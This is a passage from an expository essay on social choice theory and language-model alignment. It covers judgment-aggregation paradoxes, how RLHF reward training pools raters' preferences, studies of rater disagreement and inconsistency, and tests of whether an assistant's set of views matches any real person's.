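List and Pettit proved that no method meeting all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

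Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit call it somewhat more controversial than the others. A court might reasonably treat liability differently from the facts that determine it. But relaxing the condition slightly doesn't help much. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that lets a method treat propositions differently, as long as the group's judgment on each depends only on people's judgments on that one. If the method must also respect unanimous judgments, and the propositions are connected richly enough, the only methods that always give complete and consistent results are dictatorships, which always copy the same person's judgments.

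Each way to avoid contradictory majority views has a drawback. A group can vote on the premises and derive the rest, but people often disagree about which propositions are the premises. It can instead accept a proposition only when a large majority does. With three propositions, requiring more than two thirds rules out contradictions, but the group then has no position on some questions, and an assistant would have to withhold a stance on those.

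The solution most relevant to assistants depends on the people rather than the method. Suppose the members of a group can stand in a line from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List proved that majority voting then gives consistent results if the number of people is odd. The person in the middle is on the majority side of every question, so the group's views are exactly that person's. This also rules out the paradox of multiple elections, however bitterly the group is divided. Either problem can arise only when disagreements cut across one another, as the judges' do.

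### Majority cycles

A Condorcet cycle, like the one in the visa example, is another contradictory combination. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a minimal case with three raters, who score three answers as follows:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Raters 1 and 3 say that answer 1 is better than answer 2, raters 2 and 3 say that answer 2 is better than answer 3, and raters 1 and 2 say that answer 3 is better than answer 1. If each comparison is treated as a yes-or-no question, two thirds of the raters say yes to each one, but nobody with a consistent ranking could say yes to all three. Brams and colleagues translated rankings into yes-or-no questions in this way to prove that every majority cycle is a case of the paradox of multiple elections.

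The US House of Representatives may have had such a cycle in August 1846. Members were deciding whether to give President Polk $2 million for negotiations with Mexico, and whether to attach the Wilmot Proviso, a ban on slavery in any land acquired. Using the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of members' preferences, Brams and colleagues find that members preferred the money with the ban to the money without it by 93 to 79, the money without the ban to doing nothing by about three to one, and doing nothing to the money with the ban by 107 to 65. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well Riker judged what each group of members wanted.

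A pooled ranking can be consistent even if no voter holds it. In another of Brams and colleagues' examples, three voters rank four options b > a > c > d, c > a > b > d and d > a > b > c. Majority votes on every pair give the ranking a > b > c > d. No voter holds that ranking, and none of them puts a first. So even if an assistant's views are consistent with each other, it doesn't follow that anyone holds them.

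Because each answer gets a single score, the answers to one prompt can't be ranked in a cycle. But if a user asks about each pair of options in a separate prompt, nothing in the scoring would stop the assistant from answering that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

Language models do give circular answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between two items, varying the wording and the order of the items. In one task, the models chose which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B preferred sacrificing a male athlete to sacrificing a male executive, and the executive to an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. A single ranking plus random noise could not explain such results,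 even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed.

They suggest that each language model has several consistent rankings, which come from the many people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, and that its choices mix these rankings. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the choices better than one with a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

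It is hard to attribute this inconsistency to differences in values, because Chawla and colleagues found that the models also gave inconsistent answers about which of two US cities has more people. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers took nearly five rankings for city populations and between two and three for whom to sacrifice. City populations don't depend on anyone's values, so something besides pooled moral disagreement must cause at least some of the inconsistency. The researchers say they are describing the models' behavior and make no claim about its mechanism.

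### From ballots to training

Reward training follows Borda scores under ideal conditions, while the paradoxes above come from majority votes. With two possible answers to a question, the two rules agree. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer A to B, and let $D$ again be how often each answer appears, so that $D(A)+D(B)=1$. Self-comparisons still count as half a win, so

$$\mathrm{Borda}(A)=\tfrac12 D(A)+p\,D(B),\qquad \mathrm{Borda}(B)=(1-p)\,D(A)+\tfrac12 D(B)$$

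$$\mathrm{Borda}(A)-\mathrm{Borda}(B)=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(D(A)+D(B)\big)=p-\tfrac12$$

A has the higher Borda score exactly when more than half the raters prefer it, however common the two answers are. This result is hard to object to for a single question. In a companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit cite May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only method of choosing between two options that meets a few attractive conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight. Problems can arise when the majority answers to several questions are combined.

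Suppose raters judge answers to three questions: whether to legalize assisted dying, whether to admit more immigrants and whether to cut income tax. A third of the raters would answer yes, yes, no; another third yes, no, yes; and the rest no, yes, yes. On each question, two thirds of raters prefer the yes answer, so training gives it a score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the no answer.

If the starting model was equally likely to say yes or no and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained assistant says yes to each question 99.9% of the time. Asked the three questions in separate conversations, it says yes to all three 99.7% of the time, which no rater does. With $\beta$ at 1, it says yes to each question two thirds of the time, the same as the share of raters who say yes. But its three answers together still match no rater's views 56% of the time, because it answers independently in each conversation.

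*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a more realistic model, in which answers share features and each person's preferences are a weighted sum of those features. Standard training on pooled choices has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each query and gives the answer that rater picks. Under this lottery, a user who asks about assisted dying and then about tax may get answers picked by two different people.

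Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this lottery has the same expected effect as drawing one rater to answer every query, provided that raters choose without error and each is equally likely to have judged any query. Drawing one rater is known as random dictatorship, and a later section considers it as a remedy. The two methods are equal because the calculation adds up welfare one query at a time, which leaves out any value a person places on the assistant's answers being coherent as a set.

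### How training differs from a vote

In a referendum, the count on one proposition has no effect on the count on another. But an assistant answers every question with the same network, and as Halpern and colleagues emphasize, the shared parameters tie the score of one answer to the scores of others. This link can remove the paradox. Suppose the reward model in the example above can detect only how left-wing an answer is, and the left-wing answers are yes to assisted dying, yes to immigration and no to the tax cut. Two thirds of raters choose the left-wing answer on the first two questions, and one third choose it on the tax cut. If the questions are equally common in the data, left-wing answers win five ninths of all comparisons. The model therefore scores them slightly higher on every question, and training favours yes, yes, no, which is exactly the profile that a third of the raters hold.

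The drawback is that training now goes against two thirds of the raters on tax. A one-feature model also could never have favoured yes, no, yes on the environmental bonds, even though those were the majority's answers. Real reward models have vastly more features, so they fall somewhere between this case and fully separate scores, and nobody can tell from the theory alone where a particular model falls. Shared parameters also don't reliably favour profiles that people hold, and they allowed a fitted model to reverse a preference that all its raters shared.

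The KL penalty may also pull the assistant towards sets of views that real people hold, because it keeps the assistant close to the starting model. That model learned from text written by people, whose opinions on different subjects tend to go together in familiar ways. The strength of this effect would have to be measured.

The calculations by Wojtowicz and colleagues have similar limits. The researchers assume that users ask the same mix of queries that raters judged and that the features stay fixed. They say that if training changes the features, as it often does, their guarantees apply only to the approximation. The trained model also matches the lottery only on average across queries, so it needn't follow the raters' split on any one of them.

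Voters in a referendum also all answer the same questions, whereas two raters rarely judge the same prompts, and each rater judges only a tiny part of the data. Raters never see many contested questions, so those questions have no majority answer to follow. On the others, the ratings may come from only a few people.

This makes the comparison with voting less exact, but it also means that two questions are now enough to produce a profile that nobody holds. Suppose fifty raters favour assisted dying and oppose more immigration, and another fifty think the reverse. If all hundred judged both questions, each would end in a tie. Suppose instead that the developer sends the assisted dying prompt to thirty raters from the first group and twenty from the second, and the immigration prompt to the other fifty. Yes wins both questions by thirty to twenty, although none of the hundred raters would say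 yes to both.

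## Is disagreement among raters error or a difference in values?

A position that hardly anybody holds can be more accurate than the ones people do hold. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton published the results of a contest at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The 787 usable guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and Galton gave the true weight as 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that the one-pound difference was a copying error. The organiser's letter gives the weight as 1,197 pounds, exactly the average, and only one visitor had guessed it.

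Galton preferred the middle guess of 1,208 pounds, which was off by 11 pounds, because a majority of the visitors would have thought any other figure too high or too low. That is a reason to call the middle guess fair, but it doesn't show that the guess is likely to be accurate.

Averaging worked because the ox had a weight regardless of what anyone thought, and because people's mistakes mostly cancelled. Suppose each guess is the truth plus a bias $b$ that everyone shares plus a personal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two people's personal errors have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ guesses is

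$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Extra guesses shrink only the part divided by $n$. The standard deviation in Galton's data was about 62 pounds, so with no bias and no correlation, an average of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 2 pounds. A correlation of 0.01 would raise that to 6.6 pounds, and a million more guesses would reduce it only to 6.2.

Condorcet's jury theorem is the equivalent for yes-or-no questions. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, the majority is correct about 98% of the time. Those people would also tend to split about sixty–forty, like the imaginary raters judging assisted dying, so you can't tell from the split alone whether the minority is mistaken. The theorem requires a correct answer that is independent of the votes. Someone who thinks moral questions have such answers could apply it to assisted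 dying, but would also have to think that people get them right more often than not and don't share too many of the same mistakes.

### From the ox to the reward model

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, adopt Galton's idea by name. They call their central assumption "wisdom of the crowd" and illustrate it with the ox. A rater's label $Z$ is 1 for preferring answer A, 0 for preferring B and something in between for a weaker preference. The assumption is that

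$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=P(A\succ B)$$

where the right-hand side is the chance that a random member of the whole population prefers A. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary training on two-way choices already assumes this.

The quantity that corresponds to the ox's weight is therefore the share of people who prefer an answer, as in an opinion poll. If 60% of the population prefers A, that is a fact, and a large enough random sample of raters will reveal it even if none of them is mistaken about anything. The assumption can therefore hold perfectly on a contested question. The problem arises when the developer treats the 60% as a measure of how good A is and trains the assistant to favour it.

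Liu and colleagues also suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. That would make the label precise, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets for which they could get each rater's individual judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. They called a pair divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), was 0.27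 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
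| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the disagreement in the last row looks much like the errors people make when guessing the weight of an ox, since some raters may have missed a mistake that others noticed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error.

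Raters can also disagree without making an error or differing in values. Someone who likes bullet points and someone who likes paragraphs may agree about everything important. When a request is ambiguous, two raters may choose different answers without really disagreeing, because they interpreted the request differently. The rows about refusals come closest to contested questions. One pair that divided raters concerned acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Very few of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 fall in these rows. The researchers developed the categories on only 100 pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, but the results suggest that pooling ordinary preference data mostly means averaging tastes.

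Reward models trained on this data scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 scores combined across raters, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on which was better. The average gap was 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 points when most raters considered the pair a tie.

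Part of the reason for this is that combining the labels before training hides close splits, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on every rater's judgment separately. In the idealized theory, the two responses in an evenly split pair get equal scores. A real reward model has to predict the split from the text, and these models did that badly. Reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number were better at recognizing divided pairs. A developer could use those predictions to decide when an assistant should stay neutral, which a later section discusses, but still wouldn't know why the raters disagreed.

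### Disagreement on value-laden prompts

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to collect the moral disagreement that ordinary datasets mostly lack. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each person to have two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. Participants rated up to four models' replies to each opening message.

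The models' rankings varied with the topic and with who was rating them. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

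Some of these shifts are probably noise, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. People also chose their own topics, so a difference between groups may reflect what they asked about. The researchers partly addressed this by finding clusters of nearly identical prompts. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

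Participants also disagreed about whether values should matter. On average, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. They rated the importance of an assistant being aligned with their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so most prompts have only one rater, which makes agreement hard to measure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

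The same team also surveyed 15,000 people in those countries, using everyday requests such as "Help me talk to my mom." Participants chose among four replies, most of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of values, and the overall distributions were similar across countries. Training a separate assistant for each country would therefore leave most of this disagreement in place.

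Part of the spread must be noise, though, because each participant saw only about fourteen prompts on the two main value dimensions. With so few prompts, even people with identical values would have ended up with different averages if they chose somewhat erratically.

A dataset can also hide disagreement if the answers it offers raters all express similar values. A religious rater and a secular rater who both see four secular replies may well pick the same one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

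*PLURAL* (2026) is larger than Community Alignment, with about 500,000 preference examples representing people in 20 countries. But the examples were generated from answers to a values survey and include no rater's actual choice between two replies, so they can't show how often raters make mistakes.

Forcing raters to choose one answer can also exaggerate disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each answer separately. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 value-laden prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. For example, a rater could accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year of Malaysia's independence. Two raters who would accept both answers appear to disagree if they have to pick one and choose differently.

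The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have passed the same test. Their written reasons are more informative, because some participants defended the less popular answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that raters have preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many do not. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between surveys. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind.

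Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters were consistent by finding pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical material. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

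In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. The researchers attributed 57% of these to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences, 9% to problems with the rating task and 2% to genuine but unsettled views. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

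These percentages describe only ratings that failed the consistency test, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no preference. Exact repeats are also most likely in short, formulaic exchanges, which give raters little to have a preference about. On value-laden content, the researchers mostly found constructed preferences, which still carry some information about what a person cares about.

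The wording of a prompt also affected ratings. When PluriHarms raters judged two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. This part of the study used only three such pairs of prompts.

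The inconsistency leaned in one direction, which is more worrying for anyone relying on averages because such errors don't cancel out as the errors did in the ox example. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

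The scale itself may also produce some of the correlation, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the raters a developer removes as unreliable tend to be more permissive, removing them also removes some of the support for a permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

People's general principles seem steadier than their individual ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants what they had written two years earlier, in 2023, about how AI should behave. Of them, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% made edits, mostly small ones. But when the same people scored and ranked four models after talking to them, their top-scored model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. Agreeing with one's own old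 statement is an easy test, and some of the models were very similar, so the contrast is less sharp than these numbers suggest. Still, a person can have stable values and apply them unreliably to a particular pair of answers.

### What a developer would need to collect

Having raters judge the same pair of answers twice can separate some of the noise from conviction. In the opening section, one imaginary group of raters all leaned slightly towards answer A on assisted dying, and another group was bitterly split. In either group, two raters drawn at random would agree about 52% of the time. But if each rater judged the pair twice, those in the first group would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, compared with 99% in the split group.

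In general, if rater $i$ chooses A with probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The left-hand side is the total variation in the choices. On the right, the first term is the variation from raters' inconsistency with themselves, and the second is the variation from stable differences between raters. With one judgment per rater, a developer can estimate only the total.

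Few studies have the same rater score the same items twice. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months, and the two rounds agreed with a kappa of 0.54. That is higher than the agreement between different raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but it comes from one person doing a different task. The rater also seemed to have become more critical with practice, so a changed score wasn't necessarily careless.

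Asking raters the same question again is useful only if the developer records who made each judgment. With those records, the developer can also check whether a person's choice on assisted dying fits their choices on related questions. A random choice would be unlikely to fit. An early public dataset from Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, but it has only one rater per prompt and doesn't identify the raters.

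Working conditions can also affect many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may shift raters' judgments in a shared direction, and pooling wouldn't remove that shift. They have no data yet, and they note that researchers can rarely see raters' workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

Even a perfectly consistent rater may be mistaken. Suppose three raters compare answers about a proposed assisted dying law, and all three choose answer B every time. The first opposes the law because they mistakenly believe it lets doctors act without the patient's consent. The second opposes it because they believe ending a life is always wrong. The third has no objection to the law but takes "helpful" to mean "cautious". Their choices are identical, so a developer would need their reasons to tell them apart. Community Alignment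 includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons. With such reasons, a developer could correct the first rater's mistake, clarify the instructions for the third, and ask all three again.

Doing this for every comparison would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help. A developer could reserve the full procedure for contested questions, where mistaking a difference in values for error does the most harm.

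## How can one tell whether a mixed set of views belongs to anyone?

Many people combine views from the left and the right, so an assistant that favours higher taxes on the rich and tighter borders may share that combination with real people, even if its views seem to come from several different people. Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, sorted 10,357 US adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about politics and values. Only 38% of the public belongs to the four groups that the researchers call highly ideological. The largest group, with 18% of the public, is liberal on economics but more worried about crime and more supportive of immigration restrictions than the other mostly Democratic groups.

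One can't conclude that nobody holds a set of views just because it is mixed. People may hold that particular mixture, and the usual summary of someone's politics, a single position between left and right, doesn't show whether they do.

### What a left–right score leaves out

Political scientists often combine a person's answers on many issues into an ideology score. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that such a score mainly measures consistency, meaning how often the person takes the liberal or the conservative side. One can infer little from it about what the person wants on any one issue.

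Broockman's own surveys covered twelve issues and offered seven policies on each, from far left (1) to far right (7). The Democratic Party's usual position was 3, the Republican Party's was 5, and a policy between them was 4. An example with two invented people shows what happens when a researcher averages answers on this scale.

| | Taxes | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 7 | 4 |
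| Lee | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Dana wants a legal maximum income and almost no immigration. Lee wants to abolish income tax and open the borders. They disagree on both issues as much as the scale allows, but each person's answers average 4, so both are classed as moderates, as is someone who chose 4 on both issues. An assistant with an average of 4 could resemble any of these three people, or none of them.

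Most people in Broockman's survey had average scores near 4. But on the typical issue, only 18% chose the policy at 4, and about 45% chose one more extreme than either party's position. People with scores near the middle of a standard ideology scale were no more likely to support moderate policies than people with extreme scores.

Some of this mixture could be noise of the kind Converse found. To check, Broockman asked 515 people the questions twice. If their answers reflected only a general ideology plus random error, two answers on the same issue would correlate about as weakly as answers on two different issues. But the correlation averaged 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different issues. People evidently have lasting views on particular issues that their other views don't predict well.

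An ideology score can also make a representative position look extreme. In another of Broockman's examples, a legislator polls the five voters in a district on five issues and votes with the majority each time (L is liberal and C is conservative).

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | L | C | L | C | L |
| Voter 2 | C | L | L | L | C |
| Voter 3 | L | L | L | C | C |
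| Voter 4 | L | C | C | L | L |
| Voter 5 | C | L | C | L | L |
| Legislator | L | L | L | L | L |

The legislator scores as more liberal than every voter, even though most voters agree with the legislator on each issue. Broockman concludes that the legislator is not out of step with the voters, despite the score. The example also illustrates the paradox of multiple elections, because no voter holds all of the legislator's positions.

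### The dispute over moderates

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, question whether people with middling scores are mostly like Dana and Lee. They point out that a genuine centrist also gives a mixture of liberal and conservative answers to yes-or-no questions. Someone content with the present minimum wage will oppose both abolishing it (a liberal answer) and raising it to $15 an hour (a conservative one). With enough questions, a centrist's mixture should be predictable in a way that Dana's is not.

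Fowler and colleagues used this idea to sort 285,485 survey respondents into three types. The first type has a position $x_i$ on a left–right line, and the chance that such a person says yes to question $j$ is

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the point on the line at which the question divides people and $\beta_j$ is how sharply it divides them. For the second type, whose views don't follow the line, the chance of a yes is a number $\lambda_j$ that depends only on the question. The third type is inattentive and says yes half the time. By this method, 72.8% of respondents were of the first type, 20.7% of the second and 6.5% of the third. Many of the first type were near the middle of the line, and Fowler and colleagues consider these people real moderates.

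They also checked whether the people they had identified as moderates behaved like moderates. In a survey with two questions on the minimum wage, these people were much more likely than others to oppose both abolishing it and raising it to $15. On a separate set of questions, the moderates took unpopular positions less often than committed liberals or conservatives did.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, object to how the method defines the second type. Because $\lambda_j$ is the same for everyone of that type, they must all share one set of views, apart from random variation. Dana and Lee therefore could not both belong to the second type. People of the first type can be anywhere along a line, but those of the second must be close to a single point. Most people will be nearer to a line than to a point, whatever they think about politics, so the method will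 tend to assign them to the first type.

To test this, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated voters whose views they knew. They created 5,000 voters of each of three kinds, who all answered the same 75 questions, five on each of 15 subjects. The first kind's views on one subject were unrelated to their views on any other. A left–right ideology determined half the variation in the second kind's views and all of it in the third kind's.

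When they applied Fowler and colleagues' method to these answers, it put 75% of the voters with unrelated views in the left–right category. It labelled 44% of them moderates, compared with 18% of the voters who really were ideological, although all three kinds of voter held moderate views equally often. In a second simulation, in their *Online Appendix*, they added a bloc of like-minded libertarians, who filled the second category. The method then put 97% of the voters with unrelated views in the left–right category.

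These results show that 73% could be far too high, but they don't give a better estimate. Broockman and Lauderdale cite studies in which one left–right dimension explains 25% to 30% of the variation in opinion, but that figure can't be read as a share of people. They say that settling the matter would require putting questions with graded answers to the same people more than once.

Some newer evidence fits their side of the argument. In *A Political Spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) asked 508 Americans to place themselves between liberal and conservative, both overall and on each of 13 issues. Those who put themselves near the middle overall varied more from issue to issue than those nearer the ends, and simulations suggested that the limits of the scale couldn't fully explain the difference. If the people in the middle had been consistent centrists, they would have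 varied no more than anyone else. The sample was small, though, and people's own labels may not match the policies they support.

Even by Fowler and colleagues' figures, one in five Americans has real views that a left–right line describes badly. An assistant's views may therefore not fit the line and still resemble those of many people.

### Groups and their members

A group's average views may describe none of its members, so finding the group whose average an assistant matches best, such as Democrats or people over 65, doesn't show that anyone in that group shares the assistant's mix of views. If half a group agrees with Dana and half with Lee, the group averages a centrist 4 on both taxes and immigration, even though none of its members is a centrist.

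Even people grouped by their political values disagree with one another. In the group that Kiley and colleagues call the Unconventional Right, 43% say abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, 53% approve of President Trump's performance, and about half want to deport undocumented immigrants. An assistant that gave that answer on abortion in 43% of conversations would match the group exactly, but the group's members presumably don't change their minds from one conversation to the next.

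An assistant that sides with a group's majority on every question may still express a combination of views that few of its members hold. If a group splits 55–45 on each of ten questions, and its members' answers to different questions are unrelated, only about one member in 400 is on the majority side of all ten. A researcher therefore has to give the assistant the same survey and compare its full set of answers with those of individual respondents.

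### Four tests for a profile

The most direct test is to look for a respondent who gives exactly the same answers as the assistant. One match shows that somebody holds that set of views, as long as the respondent was paying attention and didn't match by luck. Failing to find a match shows very little when there are many questions, as with the 28 propositions in Los Angeles County, because real voters may not match each other either. In Broockman's district, no two voters match exactly. The test is most useful for a few closely related questions, like the three environmental bonds on the Los Angeles ballot.

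A second test is to find the respondent who disagrees with the assistant on the fewest questions. To interpret that number, the researcher also needs to know how many questions each respondent disagrees on with the other respondent most like them. Survey researchers already use a version of this measure to look for fraud. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, searched more than 1,000 survey datasets for respondents with almost identical answers and treated a match on more than 85% of the questions as a likely sign of fabrication.

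Pew Research Center's *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016) argues against any fixed threshold for deciding when two respondents' answers are too similar. In an analysis of 367 international surveys, near-identical sets of answers were more common in larger samples and less common when more of the questions had at least five possible answers. Honest respondents can also answer very similarly, and Pew gives the example of Mormons answering questions about religion. A fixed threshold would be just as misleading for an assistant, so any comparison between its answers and people's has to use the same questions and the same sample.

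The nearest-respondent test can identify a profile that is far from everybody's, but it too easily passes profiles built from majority answers. In Broockman's example, the legislator differs from the nearest voter on two issues, and each voter also differs from the most similar other voter on two. The legislator therefore passes the test even though nobody in the district holds the same set of views.

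The test can be even more lenient in a larger survey. Suppose 10,000 people answer 30 yes-or-no questions, 70% of them give the same answer to each, and their answers to different questions are unrelated. The chance that a given person gives all 30 majority answers is $0.7^{30}$, or about 1 in 44,000, so probably nobody in the sample does. But the person nearest to that all-majority profile would probably differ from it on just one question, while a typical respondent's nearest neighbour would differ from them on three or four. Because the profile contains the most common answer to every question, it is closer to respondents, on average, than they are to one another.

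The average respondent in that survey is in the minority on nine of the 30 questions, so an assistant that sided with the majority on all 30 would be unusual. Researchers should therefore check for profiles that are suspiciously central as well as suspiciously remote ones.

The third test is whether the assistant's answers go together the way people's do. A researcher can fit a statistical model to the respondents' answers, calculate how probable the assistant's combination is, and compare that with the probabilities of real respondents' combinations. This can reveal an odd pairing even if the assistant's other answers are mostly close to some respondent's. For example, hardly any attentive respondent wants both to abolish the minimum wage and to raise it to $15, so the model would assign a low probability to the answers of an assistant that supported both.

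Fit depends on which combinations of views are common, so a poor fit doesn't prove that no one holds a profile. Libertarians would fit badly in a population where economic and social conservatism usually go together, but libertarians exist. The result also depends on the statistical model, as the dispute over moderates shows. Dana and Lee would look odd under a model with one left–right line, but might not under a more flexible one. Because people's views on different issues are only weakly correlated, many combinations will fit about equally well. The test is likely to be more informative about closely related questions than about, say, gun control and Medicare.

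The remaining test is to show people the assistant's whole profile and ask whether they would accept it, either as their own view or as a compromise. Of the four tests, only this one addresses whether views are "held by no one" in the sense that no one would accept them. Researchers should let people reject a profile outright instead of only choosing the better of two. They should also report results separately for each group, since a high overall acceptance rate could hide one group that rejects the profile almost unanimously.

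People probably won't accept an assistant just because its views are close to theirs on a left–right scale. Broockman and Lauderdale cite a 2018 study by Ahler and Broockman in which only 30% of voters preferred candidates whose positions suggested a similar overall ideology over candidates who shared their particular mix of views. Dana would have little reason to accept a centrist assistant, and even less to accept Lee's views, although all three have the same average position.

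Acceptance is imperfect evidence because people can call a profile acceptable without holding its views. They may also skim a long list of positions or approve of it because the wording sounds reasonable. But asking people directly lets them decide which questions matter most, whereas counting disagreements treats every question as equally important. Someone who shares 28 of an assistant's 30 stances may still reject the profile because they disagree with it on abortion and assisted dying.

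## Whose views do assistants' answers match?

Most researchers who have studied whose opinions a model reflects have compared it with groups instead of individual people. In an early and influential study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people over 65.

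Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers still use much of the method. Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer letter and treated these probabilities as the model's spread of opinion. They then compared that spread with a group's, using

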